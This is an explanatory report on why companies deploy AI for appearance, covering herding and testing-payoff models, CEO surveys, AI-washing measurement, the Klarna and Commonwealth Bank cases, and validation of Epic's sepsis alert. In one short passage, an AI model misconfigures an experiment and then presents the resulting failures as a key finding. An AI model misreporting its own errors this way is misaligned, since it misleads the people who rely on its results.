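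Education can signal ability to employers because it is harder for less capable applicants to complete. Announcing an AI deployment doesn't work this way, since a company can issue a press release about as easily whether its software is excellent or useless. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) argues that generative AI has made the problem worse, because any company can now easily produce a sophisticated account of its technology.

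If investors understood this, they would learn little from such announcements and pay little extra for the companies' shares. But once most companies have announced something, investors may suspect that a silent company has nothing to announce. The reward for deploying AI may then be mostly avoiding that suspicion.

Investors may also have fixed ideas about what companies should do. The economists Adam Brandenburger and Ben Polak showed that managers who care about the current share price may make the choices investors favor, even when the managers have better information that supports a different choice. In their model, this can happen even when a great many well-informed companies face a similar decision.

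Managers also have their own careers to think about. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy one another's investments and ignore important information they have themselves. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on that paper, showed that this can happen under weaker assumptions than Scharfstein and Stein had thought necessary.

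The chief executives of two hospital chains decide, one after the other, whether to buy an AI system. Good judges have private information that is right 80 percent of the time, while poor judges have information that is right half the time. Each executive is equally likely to be a good or a poor judge, and neither knows which they are. At the start, everyone thinks the system has a 55 percent chance of paying off. A chain that buys it will gain $5 million if it pays off and lose $10 million if it does not.

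The first executive receives favorable information, which raises the estimated chance of success to 69 percent, and buys. The second executive receives unfavorable information, which cancels out what the first purchase revealed and returns the estimated chance of success to 55 percent. At those odds, buying would lose the chain $1.75 million on average, so the second executive should refuse.

But the second executive's reputation depends on being right about the system, which still has a 55 percent chance of succeeding. An executive who judges correctly has a 62 percent chance of being a good judge, compared with 29 percent for one who judges wrongly. If employers took each decision as a sign of what the executive knew, their estimate of the chance that the second executive is a good judge would average 47 percent after buying and 43 percent after refusing. The executive therefore buys. An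 executive with favorable information would have bought too, so nobody can learn anything from the second purchase.

Scharfstein and Stein argued that herding of this kind occurs only if good judges make some of the same mistakes. The example works without that assumption, but shared mistakes would strengthen the effect. If good judges often fail together, an executive whose AI project fails alongside everyone else's looks unlucky rather than incompetent.

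The example assumes that the executives care only about their reputations and that everyone eventually learns whether the system would have paid off. Real executives usually own shares too, and some have less reason to fear for their reputations. The model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts that people with a high reputation herd less, because they trust their own information more and a bad outcome damages them less.

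Copying can also be sensible. A hospital chain can learn something from ten others' decisions to buy a system if each of them tested it first. But if nine of them simply copied the first, the ten purchases are little more informative than one, and an outsider can't tell which happened.

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell, describes three pressures that make organizations in the same field similar. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others an organization depends on, such as a funder that asks a hospital for its AI plan. Mimetic pressure leads organizations to copy others when they are unsure what to do. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn similar ideas about how to run an organization.

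The spread of the chief AI officer may be an example. *Rewiring the C-suite* (IBM Institute for Business Value, 2026) reports that 76 percent of organizations had one in 2026, up from 26 percent a year earlier. It also advises companies without one to "appoint one now," and such advice from a consulting firm can spread a practice. However, companies were using more AI that year and may have needed someone to manage it.

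An executive who copies a rival because nobody knows what works may sincerely expect the AI system to help. This imitation is signaling-driven deployment only if the executive also cares how the decision looks.

### When testing pays

A small model shows how a reward for looking advanced can stop a company from testing its AI systems. A system is fit for its use with probability *p*. Deploying a fit system earns the company *b*, and deploying an unfit one costs it *L*. A test costs *c* and always detects an unfit system, which the company then doesn't deploy. Announcing a deployment earns *s*, perhaps through a higher share price, whether or not the system is fit.

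On average, the company's two options are worth:

Deploy untested: *s* + *pb* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Test first: *p*(*b* + *s*) − *c*

Subtracting the value of deploying untested from the value of testing first shows that testing pays only if:

(1 − *p*)(*L* − *s*) > *c*

The left side is the chance that the system is unfit, multiplied by what the company saves by not deploying it. The company avoids the loss *L* but gives up the reward *s*, because it has nothing to announce.

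Suppose the hospital chain thinks the alert software has a 70 percent chance of being fit. The chain would earn $5 million if the software is fit and lose $10 million if it isn't. A test costs $1 million.

| | No reward for announcing | Reward of $7 million |
|---|---|---|
| Test first | $2.5 million | $7.4 million |
| Deploy untested | $0.5 million | $7.5 million |

The chain should test unless the reward exceeds about $6.7 million. At $7 million, it does slightly better by skipping the test.

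The chain would not deploy software it knew to be unfit, because even with the $7 million reward it would lose $3 million overall. Its executives could honestly say they would never do so. They skip the test because a bad result would force them to give up the announcement.

If the software brought no benefit even when it was fit for use, the chain would never deploy it without a reward. With the $7 million reward, deploying it untested would still earn the chain $4 million on average. This is the symbolic implementation that Elsayed describes.

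The chain has less reason to test when other people bear part of the loss. Suppose unfit software still does $10 million of harm, but the chain pays only $3 million of it and patients bear the rest. Even with no reward for announcing, deploying the software untested is now worth $2.6 million to the chain, compared with $2.5 million for testing first. Skipping the test gains the chain $100,000 but costs patients $2.1 million on average.

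The two effects add up. If the chain pays $6 million of the $10 million, it should test when there is no reward, but a reward of only $2.7 million would reverse that decision.

A company may skip a test for reasons other than appearance. If the software had a 95 percent chance of being fit, a $1 million test would save only $500,000 on average, so skipping it would be sensible. If the executives believed the chance was 95 percent when it was actually 70 percent, skipping the test would be an honest error. In both cases, an outsider would see an untested deployment.

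The model assumes that the test is perfect and immediate, that the company knows its chances, and that it cares only about average results. The most important assumption is that the company keeps the reward when the software fails. If a failure always became public and cost the company the $7 million reward, testing first would be worth $7.4 million and deploying untested $5.4 million. Testing first would then be the better choice whatever the size of the reward.

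Whether a company keeps the reward for deploying AI depends on how visible the AI's failures are. Customers notice immediately when a drive-through gets their order wrong. A failure to detect sepsis is easier to overlook, because some patients become very ill even when staff act quickly.

### What executives say

IBM (2025) surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries between February and April 2025, and 64 percent agreed that the risk of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. In IBM's *2025 CEO study* (2025), 62 percent of leaders in the UK and Ireland agreed, and 66 percent felt they had to take more risks than their rivals.

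These answers fit signaling, but they also fit an ordinary fear of losing customers to a rival with better technology. The 64 percent figure comes from a question about "some technologies," which need not be AI. Companies also often have to invest in a technology before they can understand what it is worth.

In the same survey, 65 percent of chief executives said their organizations chose AI uses based on return on investment, so at least 29 percent must have agreed with both statements. Only 37 percent thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" when adopting technology. They also said that just 25 percent of AI projects had delivered the expected return over the last few years. Signaling, excessive optimism or a willingness to try things that might fail could explain that result.

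*Chief AI Officers solving the AI ROI puzzle* (2025), a survey of chief AI officers, found that 68 percent start AI projects even if they cannot assess the impact. Yet 72 percent said their organizations risked falling behind if they did not measure AI's impact, so at least 40 percent gave both answers. Many of them apparently know they should measure more than they do.

IBM's 2026 study, also of 2,000 chief executives, shows that results fell far short of expectations. In 2024, 49 percent expected advanced AI to be mainly driving growth by 2026, but in 2026 only 10 percent said it was. Business Today's *Seven in ten CEOs say AI is already changing their core business* (2026) called this a sharp fall. The comparison is imperfect because "advanced AI" meant generative AI in the earlier survey and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, in the later one.

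After missing that forecast, 72 percent of the chief executives expected AI to be mainly driving growth by 2030. This suggests that many of them sincerely believe in AI, and those who do may skip a test even if they don't care how the deployment looks.

IBM sells AI and consulting services, and it encourages companies to adopt AI early. The foreword to the 2026 study describes AI as a moment that "rewards decisiveness and penalizes hesitation." The study reports that the quarter of companies it rated most "AI-first" had 17 percent higher revenue growth over three years. One of the five criteria for this rating was choosing AI projects more for long-term differentiation than for short-term returns. IBM cautions that such findings are not causal. A company that is already growing fast can more easily wait for a return.

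The study also recommends that companies track how much their staff use AI and treat a lack of use as "an operating failure." A hospital manager who has to report usage figures to headquarters has a reason to keep the alerts on even if the nurses ignore them. Signaling can therefore happen inside a company, with senior executives as the audience.

### Job cuts made in anticipation

Companies sometimes cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. For their *Harvard Business Review* article *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* (2026), Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives around the world in December 2025. Sixty percent said their organizations had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI, including 21 percent that had made large reductions. Only 2 percent had made large reductions because of AI they had implemented.

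The gap between 21 percent and 2 percent suggests that companies are not waiting for results before they cut jobs. But a company may cut early for reasons other than appearance. If it expects to need fewer call-center workers next year, it might reasonably stop replacing those who leave. The survey also relies on executives' own accounts of why they acted.

Those accounts may flatter the company. An executive who cuts jobs because sales are weak may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the work more efficient. The company has then credited an ordinary cut to AI, which is AI-washing if the explanation is false, but it has not deployed AI for how it looks.

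Cutting jobs early also makes a mistake harder to undo. A hospital can switch off bad software in a minute, but it may take months to replace the nurses it let go.

### Comparing talk with spending

Investors reward talk about AI, which gives companies more reason to deploy it for show. Wen and Guo cite a 2025 study by Li that found unusually high short-term share returns after companies used AI terms heavily in their disclosures. They also cite Anand and colleagues, who found that companies exaggerated their AI claims most just before issuing shares, when a high share price benefits them most.

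A company's share price may rise after an AI announcement because investors learned about a valuable project or reacted to good earnings in the same report, so the rise alone does not show that they were fooled. It would be more suspicious if prices rose just as much for companies whose claims had no substance, or if the gain disappeared once results came in.

Researchers have tried to identify such companies by comparing what they say about AI with evidence that they invest in it. Li compared US companies' statements with their research spending and AI patents. Wen and Guo reported a large gap between statements and evidence of investment in about 10.8 percent of company-quarters (one company in one quarter). Other studies put the figure at 12 to 15 percent in China.

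Wen and Guo built a larger dataset of 88,412 company-quarters from 4,892 companies listed in mainland China, covering 2019 to mid-2025. They compared annual reports, images and videos of earnings calls with patents, job advertisements, research spending and signs of computing power. To find likely cases of AI-washing, they first selected companies that ranked in the top quarter of their industry for AI talk but the bottom quarter for AI investment.

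This rule selected 21,847 company-quarters, or 24.7 percent of the total. If talk and investment were unrelated, it would select about 6 percent. Only about a quarter of the observations can be in the top quarter for talk, so nearly all of the heaviest talkers would have to be among the lightest investors. Either talking about AI almost guarantees that a Chinese company is not investing in it, or the researchers applied the rule differently from how they describe it.

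Regulators had confirmed violations in AI-related disclosures for 1,247 company-quarters, or 1.4 percent of the total. The true rate of AI-washing could be much higher because regulators miss cases, but the 24.7 percent are only possible cases. Six experts reviewed a sample of these, and their judgments agreed closely.

The main weakness of all these measures is that they can miss AI a company buys from someone else. A hospital chain that licenses excellent alert software has no AI patents and may hire no AI engineers. If it discusses the software often, it will look like a company that talks about AI without using it. Presto's early drive-through units, for example, ran on a supplier's AI, so counting Presto's patents could not have shown whether the units worked.

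Wen and Guo report that the number of listed companies mentioning AI in quarterly earnings communications grew by more than 380 percent between late 2022 and mid-2025. They consider this far faster than companies' capacity to deploy AI could plausibly have grown. But ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, after which a company could start using AI by buying subscriptions. The growth in mentions probably reflects both exaggeration and AI use that these measures do not count.

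These studies also provide little evidence about whether companies test the AI they use. The number of patents a company holds doesn't show whether it checked a system it built or ran a careful trial of a product it bought.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, introduced an AI voice bot on a customer inquiry line in mid-2025. In July, it told 45 workers that it no longer needed their jobs. The bank said the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week.

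The bank therefore had some evidence before it acted, but the figure does not obviously support the decision. Across 45 workers, 2,000 calls a week is about nine calls each per working day, or an hour and a half of work if each call took ten minutes. The workers may have had longer calls or other duties that the bot also reduced, but the bank would have needed to show this.

The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. It said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The bot could have reduced some calls while the total rose, if other customers were calling more. But the number of workers a bank needs depends on the total.

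In August, the bank reversed the cuts and apologized. It said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The workers could keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave.

The case shows a large company acting on a poor forecast of what its AI would save, and the outcome was visible within weeks. There is much less evidence that the bank wanted to impress anyone. It employed nearly 50,000 people, so cutting 45 jobs would hardly have moved its share price. A mistaken attempt to save money explains the facts at least as well. The bank corrected the mistake only after a union challenged it, and the customers who had waited longer on the phone had no similar group to represent them.

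### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish company best known for "buy now, pay later" loans, had better evidence and a stronger reason to advertise it. In February 2024, it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said customers were as satisfied as with human agents, made 25 percent fewer repeat inquiries and finished in under two minutes, compared with 11 before. It also said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, and estimated that it would raise profits by $40 million that year.

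Few companies publish so many figures about an AI system, but these covered only a month and compared groups of customers who may have had different problems. If the assistant handled simple questions and passed disputes to people, its chats would have been shorter and more pleasant even if it was no better than they were at answering the same question.

Klarna's figure of 700 agents was an estimate of equivalent work, though readers could easily have taken it to mean 700 layoffs. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats would occupy about 2,600 full-time agents handling one customer at a time. Klarna's lower figure makes sense if agents usually handle nearly four chats at once, so it does not look inflated.

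Investors took notice. Shares in Teleperformance, a French company that runs call centers for other businesses, fell sharply after the announcement.

Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, continued to promote the company's use of AI while it prepared to sell shares to the public. In December 2024, he said that Klarna had stopped hiring about a year earlier and that AI could already do all the jobs people do. Klarna went public in New York in September 2025.

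In May 2025, four months before the sale, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna would hire more people so that customers could always speak to a person. He said the company had given too much weight to cost, and that the result was "lower quality." Klarna kept using the assistant. In November 2025, it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million.

Klarna kept using AI but changed how many people it kept alongside it, though press accounts often present this as the company abandoning AI. Its early figures may have been accurate for the chats the assistant handled but of little use for understanding customers with harder problems.

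The approaching share sale gave Klarna a reason to look advanced, and it made its confident statements before it had a full year of results. But Siemiatkowski had said early on that he wanted Klarna to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig," which may mean he saw the deployment as an experiment. The company measured its results, admitted a problem at an awkward time for a share sale, and kept what worked. Signaling may well have affected what Klarna said about its AI, but it is less clear that signaling affected the decision to use AI.

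### The case for deploying early

Companies learn by using AI. A hospital can study a vendor's test results for months and still not know whether its night nurses will respond to the alerts. If it waits for complete evidence, some patients will be treated later than they could have been with the software. AI is also improving quickly, so a vendor may replace a system while a company spends a year testing it. A hospital that has connected its records and trained its staff can adopt the next system faster.

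On this view, executives who invest in AI before they can prove its value are doing their jobs, and critics who call the investment signaling are claiming to know the executives' motives. Chief executives seldom write down that they approved a project to impress investors, and they may not know how much that motive mattered.

This argument is convincing when the company learns from the deployment. A chain that turns on alerts in 12 hospitals without recording which alerts were right or which patients the software missed will have little more evidence after a year than it had at the start. The argument is also weaker when patients bear some of the burden of the hospital's learning.

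A company can usually deploy early on a small scale. Suppose the hospital chain first tries its software in a few wards, where a failure would cost $1 million instead of $10 million, and spends $1 million monitoring the results. If investors reward the announcement of a trial with the same $7 million, the trial is worth $9.2 million on average, ignoring the benefit lost through the delay, compared with $7.5 million for deploying untested everywhere. Even executives who want attention should prefer the trial. They have a reason to skip it only if investors reward a full rollout more, or if the delay is expensive.

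### Telling a signal from an experiment

A company experimenting with AI decides in advance what to measure and what result would end the project. IBM's 2026 study advises companies to set "clear exit criteria upfront" and stop low-value automation early. A dated plan with such criteria would be good evidence of an experiment, especially if the company later stopped a project because of them. But a company could write the plan for show, so its response to a bad result matters more.

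Researchers could compare how carefully a company tests the AI systems it publicizes with how carefully it tests those it uses quietly. Companies tend to publicize their larger projects, where a failure would do more damage, so they have more reason to test those projects carefully. If they tested them less, signaling would be a likely explanation.

If companies often deployed untested systems in the weeks before selling shares, but tested similar systems at other times, learning would not easily explain the pattern. The model also predicts that companies will test more when investors lose enthusiasm for AI, because the reward for an announcement falls. A researcher would have to separate this from the effect of tighter budgets, which might lead companies to cut both deployments and tests.

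*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* compares stock analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability. A similar study of chief executives could check whether those who had just won recognition were more willing than similar runners-up to delay a fashionable AI project until someone had tested it.

All of these comparisons require records of which systems companies tested and when. Annual reports rarely include these records, and patents and share prices cannot replace them. The most direct evidence of motive comes from internal messages, such as those between Presto's executives about their automation rate. The SEC obtained those messages because it suspected that Presto had misled investors. It has little reason to request messages from a hospital chain that accurately announces an untested system.

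## What it means for an AI system to be fit for a use

An AI system is fit for a use if it performs well enough at a stated task, in a stated setting and population, with the people who will work with it. A hospital that wants to test its alert software, for example, must first decide what the software has to do, for which patients, and how well. Nobody can test the claim that "the software works", because it specifies none of these.

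### Writing down the use

Suppose the small rural hospital, whose laboratory enters blood results late at night, writes down the use before switching on the alerts.

| Part of the use | The hospital's answer |
|---|---|
| Task | Warn of sepsis before the staff suspect it |
| Population | Adults on the general wards, but not in intensive care |
| Setting | Day and night, including the hours when blood results arrive late |
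| Human role | A nurse sees the patient within 15 minutes and decides whether to call a doctor |
| Costs of errors | A missed case can be fatal; a false alarm takes ten minutes of a nurse's time |
| Acceptance threshold | The software warns of at least half of all cases, and at least one alert in 20 is right |

A different answer in any row could change whether the software is fit for the use. Intensive care patients have an abnormal pulse and blood pressure for many reasons, so the software might raise far more false alarms among them. If a pharmacist also received the alerts, patients might get antibiotics sooner even though the software was no more accurate. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 article on software that examines tissue samples, recommends judging that software by its intended role, such as sorting cases or giving a second reading.

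The hospital can use the costs of errors to set its threshold. Suppose it considers treating one patient earlier to be worth 20 unnecessary checks. If *p* is the share of alerts that are right, answering them is worthwhile when:

20*p* > 1 − *p*

So *p* must be more than 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. A hospital with fewer nurses might accept only ten unnecessary checks for each correct alert, and would then need more than one alert in 11 to be correct.

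The hospital should choose the threshold before it sees any results. Once it has paid for the software and trained the staff, its executives will be tempted to accept whatever figure they get.

### Capability, clearance and popularity

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested AI models on its own staff's work to examine the gap between benchmark scores and fitness for use.

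In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. A score of 100 percent meant that it would be fine to automate the task. The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

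A score of 65 percent doesn't mean that a model could take over two-thirds of the work, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the output if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone at Epoch would have had to notice the mistake and redo the experiment.

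*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models tested in November met Epoch's standard for employees, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but Fable averaged 82 percent on the work tasks and Astra 65 percent. In October, the index had been a better guide to performance on such tasks. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, and says the two models did equally well on the tasks.

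In the same tests, Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. These results reflect one small organization's work and standards, and they do not predict how well the same models would summarize patients' records. But a hospital could use the same method to test models on its own tasks.

Regulatory clearance allows a company to sell a product for a stated purpose, but it does not establish that the product is fit for a particular use. The evidence for clearance usually comes from elsewhere, so the rural hospital would still need to check whether late blood results make the alerts useless.

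Staff approval also doesn't settle whether software is fit for a use. At a Cleveland hospital that used sepsis alerts, pharmacists appreciated them most and said they felt more connected to the doctors' decisions, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. That is a benefit, but staff may be just as happy with software that misses many patients, because they get no alert when it misses one.

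### What each kind of evidence can show

The table below lists seven kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest. Monitoring comes last because it starts once the system is in use.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's claim | What the vendor will put in writing | Whether anyone measured it, and on which patients |
| Benchmark | How systems compare on fixed tasks | Whether those tasks resemble the work |
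| Retrospective test on outside data | Accuracy on past cases from somewhere other than where the developer built the system | Whether this hospital would get the same result |
| Local validation on past cases | Accuracy on the hospital's own patients | Whether live data arrive complete and on time |
| Silent trial | Accuracy and reliability on new cases, while nobody sees the output | What the staff would do with the alerts |
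| Controlled trial | Whether patients do better with the system than without it | Whether the result holds elsewhere, or in later years |
| Monitoring in use | Whether performance changes | What would have happened without the system |

Testing the software on old records can hide the rural hospital's main problem, the delay in getting laboratory results. If the test treats each blood result as available when the nurse drew the sample, the software will appear to warn earlier than it could have. A silent trial avoids this because the software receives each result only when the laboratory reports it, as it would in real use.

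Hospitals do run silent trials. In Britain's National Health Service, software that looks for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays first ran in "shadow mode," with its output hidden from clinicians. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, researchers used the findings to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that methods for silent trials vary widely and cited earlier work noting the lack of formal guidance. If a vendor mentions a silent trial, the hospital should ask how long it ran and who checked the results.

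The ranking compares evidence about the same use. A controlled trial in a city emergency department may be less informative for the rural hospital than a silent trial on its own wards. *AI as an intervention* notes that randomized trials, which assign patients by chance to receive the AI or not, are also expensive. Few small hospitals could run one for every product they buy.

Small hospitals have trouble even with local validation. Suppose the rural hospital treats 70 sepsis patients a year and the software flags 42 (60 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 71 percent, so after a full year the hospital still can't be confident that the software meets its 50 percent threshold. It could pool its results with those of similar hospitals. It could also learn some things from a few nights of testing, such as whether alerts arrive before nurses recognize the sepsis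 themselves.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of a gap between a vendor's figures and an outside test is a sepsis alert from Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The alert used a statistical formula, far simpler than the leading AI systems of 2026, to score each patient's risk every 15 minutes.

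Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.63.

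The researchers also counted the alerts the model would have raised at a score of 6 or higher, which was within Epic's recommended range. The other cells in this table follow from the totals they published.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that get an alert, here 843 of 2,552, or 33 percent. Specificity is the share of other stays that get no alert, here 83 percent. Prevalence is the share of all stays that involve sepsis, here 6.6 percent. The share of alerts that are right, called the positive predictive value, depends on all three:

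share right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

= (0.33 × 0.066) ÷ (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) ≈ 0.12

About 12 percent of alerts were therefore right, compared with 6.6 percent if the software had picked patients at random. False alarms outnumbered correct alerts mainly because there were 14 times as many patients without sepsis as with it.

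Prevalence can change the result a great deal even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

| Prevalence of sepsis | Share of alerts that are right | Alerts for each correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 52 |
| 4% | 7% | 13 |
| 6.6% | 12% | 8 |
| 12% | 21% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 3 |

Hospitals with more sepsis should therefore see fewer false alarms for each correct alert. But sensitivity and specificity also vary between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes a study of nine hospitals in which sepsis prevalence ranged from 4 to 12 percent and the model's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest AUROCs were at the two hospitals with the most sepsis, so those hospitals probably benefited much less from high prevalence than the table suggests.

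Epic's figures were not necessarily false. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic had not made an error but had defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognized, at the time they recognized it. This is of little use to a hospital, which wants to find patients whose sepsis its staff have not yet noticed.

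The model flagged only 183 sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics. Staff had already treated the other 660 correctly flagged patients in time. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reported that Epic told Healthcare IT News the model would probably have caught those 183 patients in real use. Epic also said that the Michigan researchers had used a threshold suited to a rapid response team rather than to ward staff, and that each health system had to choose its own threshold.

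The alerts would have flagged 38 patients for each one the staff had missed. If the rural hospital is willing to make up to 20 unnecessary checks to treat one patient earlier, this is too many, even though 12 percent of the alerts were right. A hospital willing to make 40 would accept the alerts. Raising the threshold, as Epic suggested for ward staff, would reduce false alarms but miss more patients.

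### Later studies of the same alert

Most later tests of the first version also had weak results. Patel and colleagues combined three studies covering 922,754 patients and estimated an AUROC of 0.65, below Epic's range. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7 percent and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

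Yet a randomized trial of the Epic model at MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital system, found a benefit. Before the trial, MetroHealth ran the score in the background to validate it on its own patients, according to an Ohio Hospital Association presentation (2021). For some patients in the trial, emergency department staff saw a warning flag and a pharmacist received an automatic notice. Among 598 patients with sepsis, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. Over 28 days, the median number of days alive and out of the hospital was 24.1 with the alerts and 22.5 without them, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*.

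According to Case Western Reserve University, Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, said other recent studies had tested the score "in isolation," which did not reflect how a hospital would use it. In Relias Media's *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions*, Andrew Wong, who led the Michigan study, said the model triggered too often and caught few cases that clinicians had not already found. Both results can be right, because a mediocre score may still help when a pharmacist acts on it quickly.

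The trial tested the alert and the pharmacist together, so some of the benefit may have come from the pharmacist. Hospital Healthcare Europe noted that the trial did not find a significant difference in hospital deaths or length of stay. The trial is still the strongest evidence that this alert helped patients, but it applies to an emergency department with pharmacists ready to respond.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and it is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, including Michigan's and MetroHealth. The old version ran silently alongside the new one. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

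The researchers set the alert at each site to catch 60 percent of cases. The threshold score was 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have missed many more patients at Emory's threshold. Between 13 and 26 percent of the alerts were correct.

At Michigan, 13 percent of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 12 percent in the 2021 study. Sensitivity rose from 33 to 60 percent, while specificity was 83 percent in both studies. The share of alerts that were correct barely changed because the newer study counted fewer hospital stays as sepsis, 4.1 percent instead of 6.6 percent. At the older prevalence, about 20 percent of the new version's alerts would have been correct.

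The 60 percent figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the score in the first hour if a basic blood test has not come back, so the study excluded people who already had sepsis by then. They made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10 percent at Emory. With them included, the alert caught about 42 percent of Michigan's cases and 54 percent of Emory's. Some of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that the staff needed no alert.

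Measured performance also depends on how researchers count alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the second version in 2026 and found an AUROC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once, but 0.62 when each prediction counted separately. The share of correct alerts was 14.5 percent by stay and about 4 percent by prediction. The figures for stays are the relevant ones for a hospital that uses the first alert to put a patient on a watchlist. If a nurse has to answer every alert, the figures for separate predictions are closer to what the nurse will see.

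### Why evidence ages

A test result describes how a system performed at the time of the test, with the patients and staff it had then. The system, the patients or the staff can change after the hospital signs the contract.

A vendor may replace the model or change the prompt, which is the set of written instructions a generative AI system receives with each task. If a vendor adds "keep it under 100 words" to the prompt of its patient-summary software, the summaries may start leaving out allergies even though the model is the same. The patients can change too. COVID-19 often causes fever and rapid breathing, which are also signs of sepsis, so a sepsis score tested in 2019 was being used on a very different group of patients in 2020.

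The staff may also come to rely on the software. Suppose nurses recognize 80 percent of sepsis cases in time on their own, and the software warns of 60 percent. If they miss different patients independently, together they catch 92 percent:

1 − (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.92

But if the nurses gradually stop looking for sepsis in patients without an alert, and their own rate falls to 50 percent, the combined rate is back to 80 percent. If the nurses' rate falls further, patients are worse off than before the hospital bought the software. This could happen even if the software's accuracy stayed the same, so the hospital would have to monitor all its sepsis cases, including those without alerts.

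Using the alerts also makes their accuracy harder to measure. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if a doctor had ordered a laboratory culture and antibiotics. An alert may lead a doctor to order both, which can make the alert count as correct. A correct alert can also look like a false alarm if prompt treatment stops the infection before it damages any organs. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the four health systems switched versions, which suggests that the alerts did not greatly distort their results.

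### When an old test covers a new version

The 2021 Michigan study provides little evidence about the second version of Epic's alert. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic replaced the formula with a different kind of model, trained it on each hospital's own data and adopted a new definition of sepsis. A hospital that rejected the new version because of the old study would be relying on outdated evidence, as would one that accepted it because of an old success. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations still used the first version, so a hospital also needs to know which version it has.

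Many updates are smaller, and for these the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same past patients and compare the alerts. Suppose it uses 10,000 stays, 700 of them with sepsis, and the versions disagree on 100. Overall accuracy cannot have changed by more than one percentage point. But if all 100 were sepsis cases that only the old version caught, sensitivity would have fallen by about 14 points. The hospital should therefore review those 100 records before accepting the update.

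If the two versions give the same output for every patient, the old accuracy figures still apply to similar patients. The results of a controlled trial still apply only if staff also see and use the alerts in the same way. For example, a vendor might leave the model unchanged but move the alert from a pop-up window to a small icon, which nurses might overlook.

This comparison is harder with generative AI, because two versions will word almost every summary differently. Someone has to read the summaries and judge whether the differences matter.

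### Systems with too many uses to test

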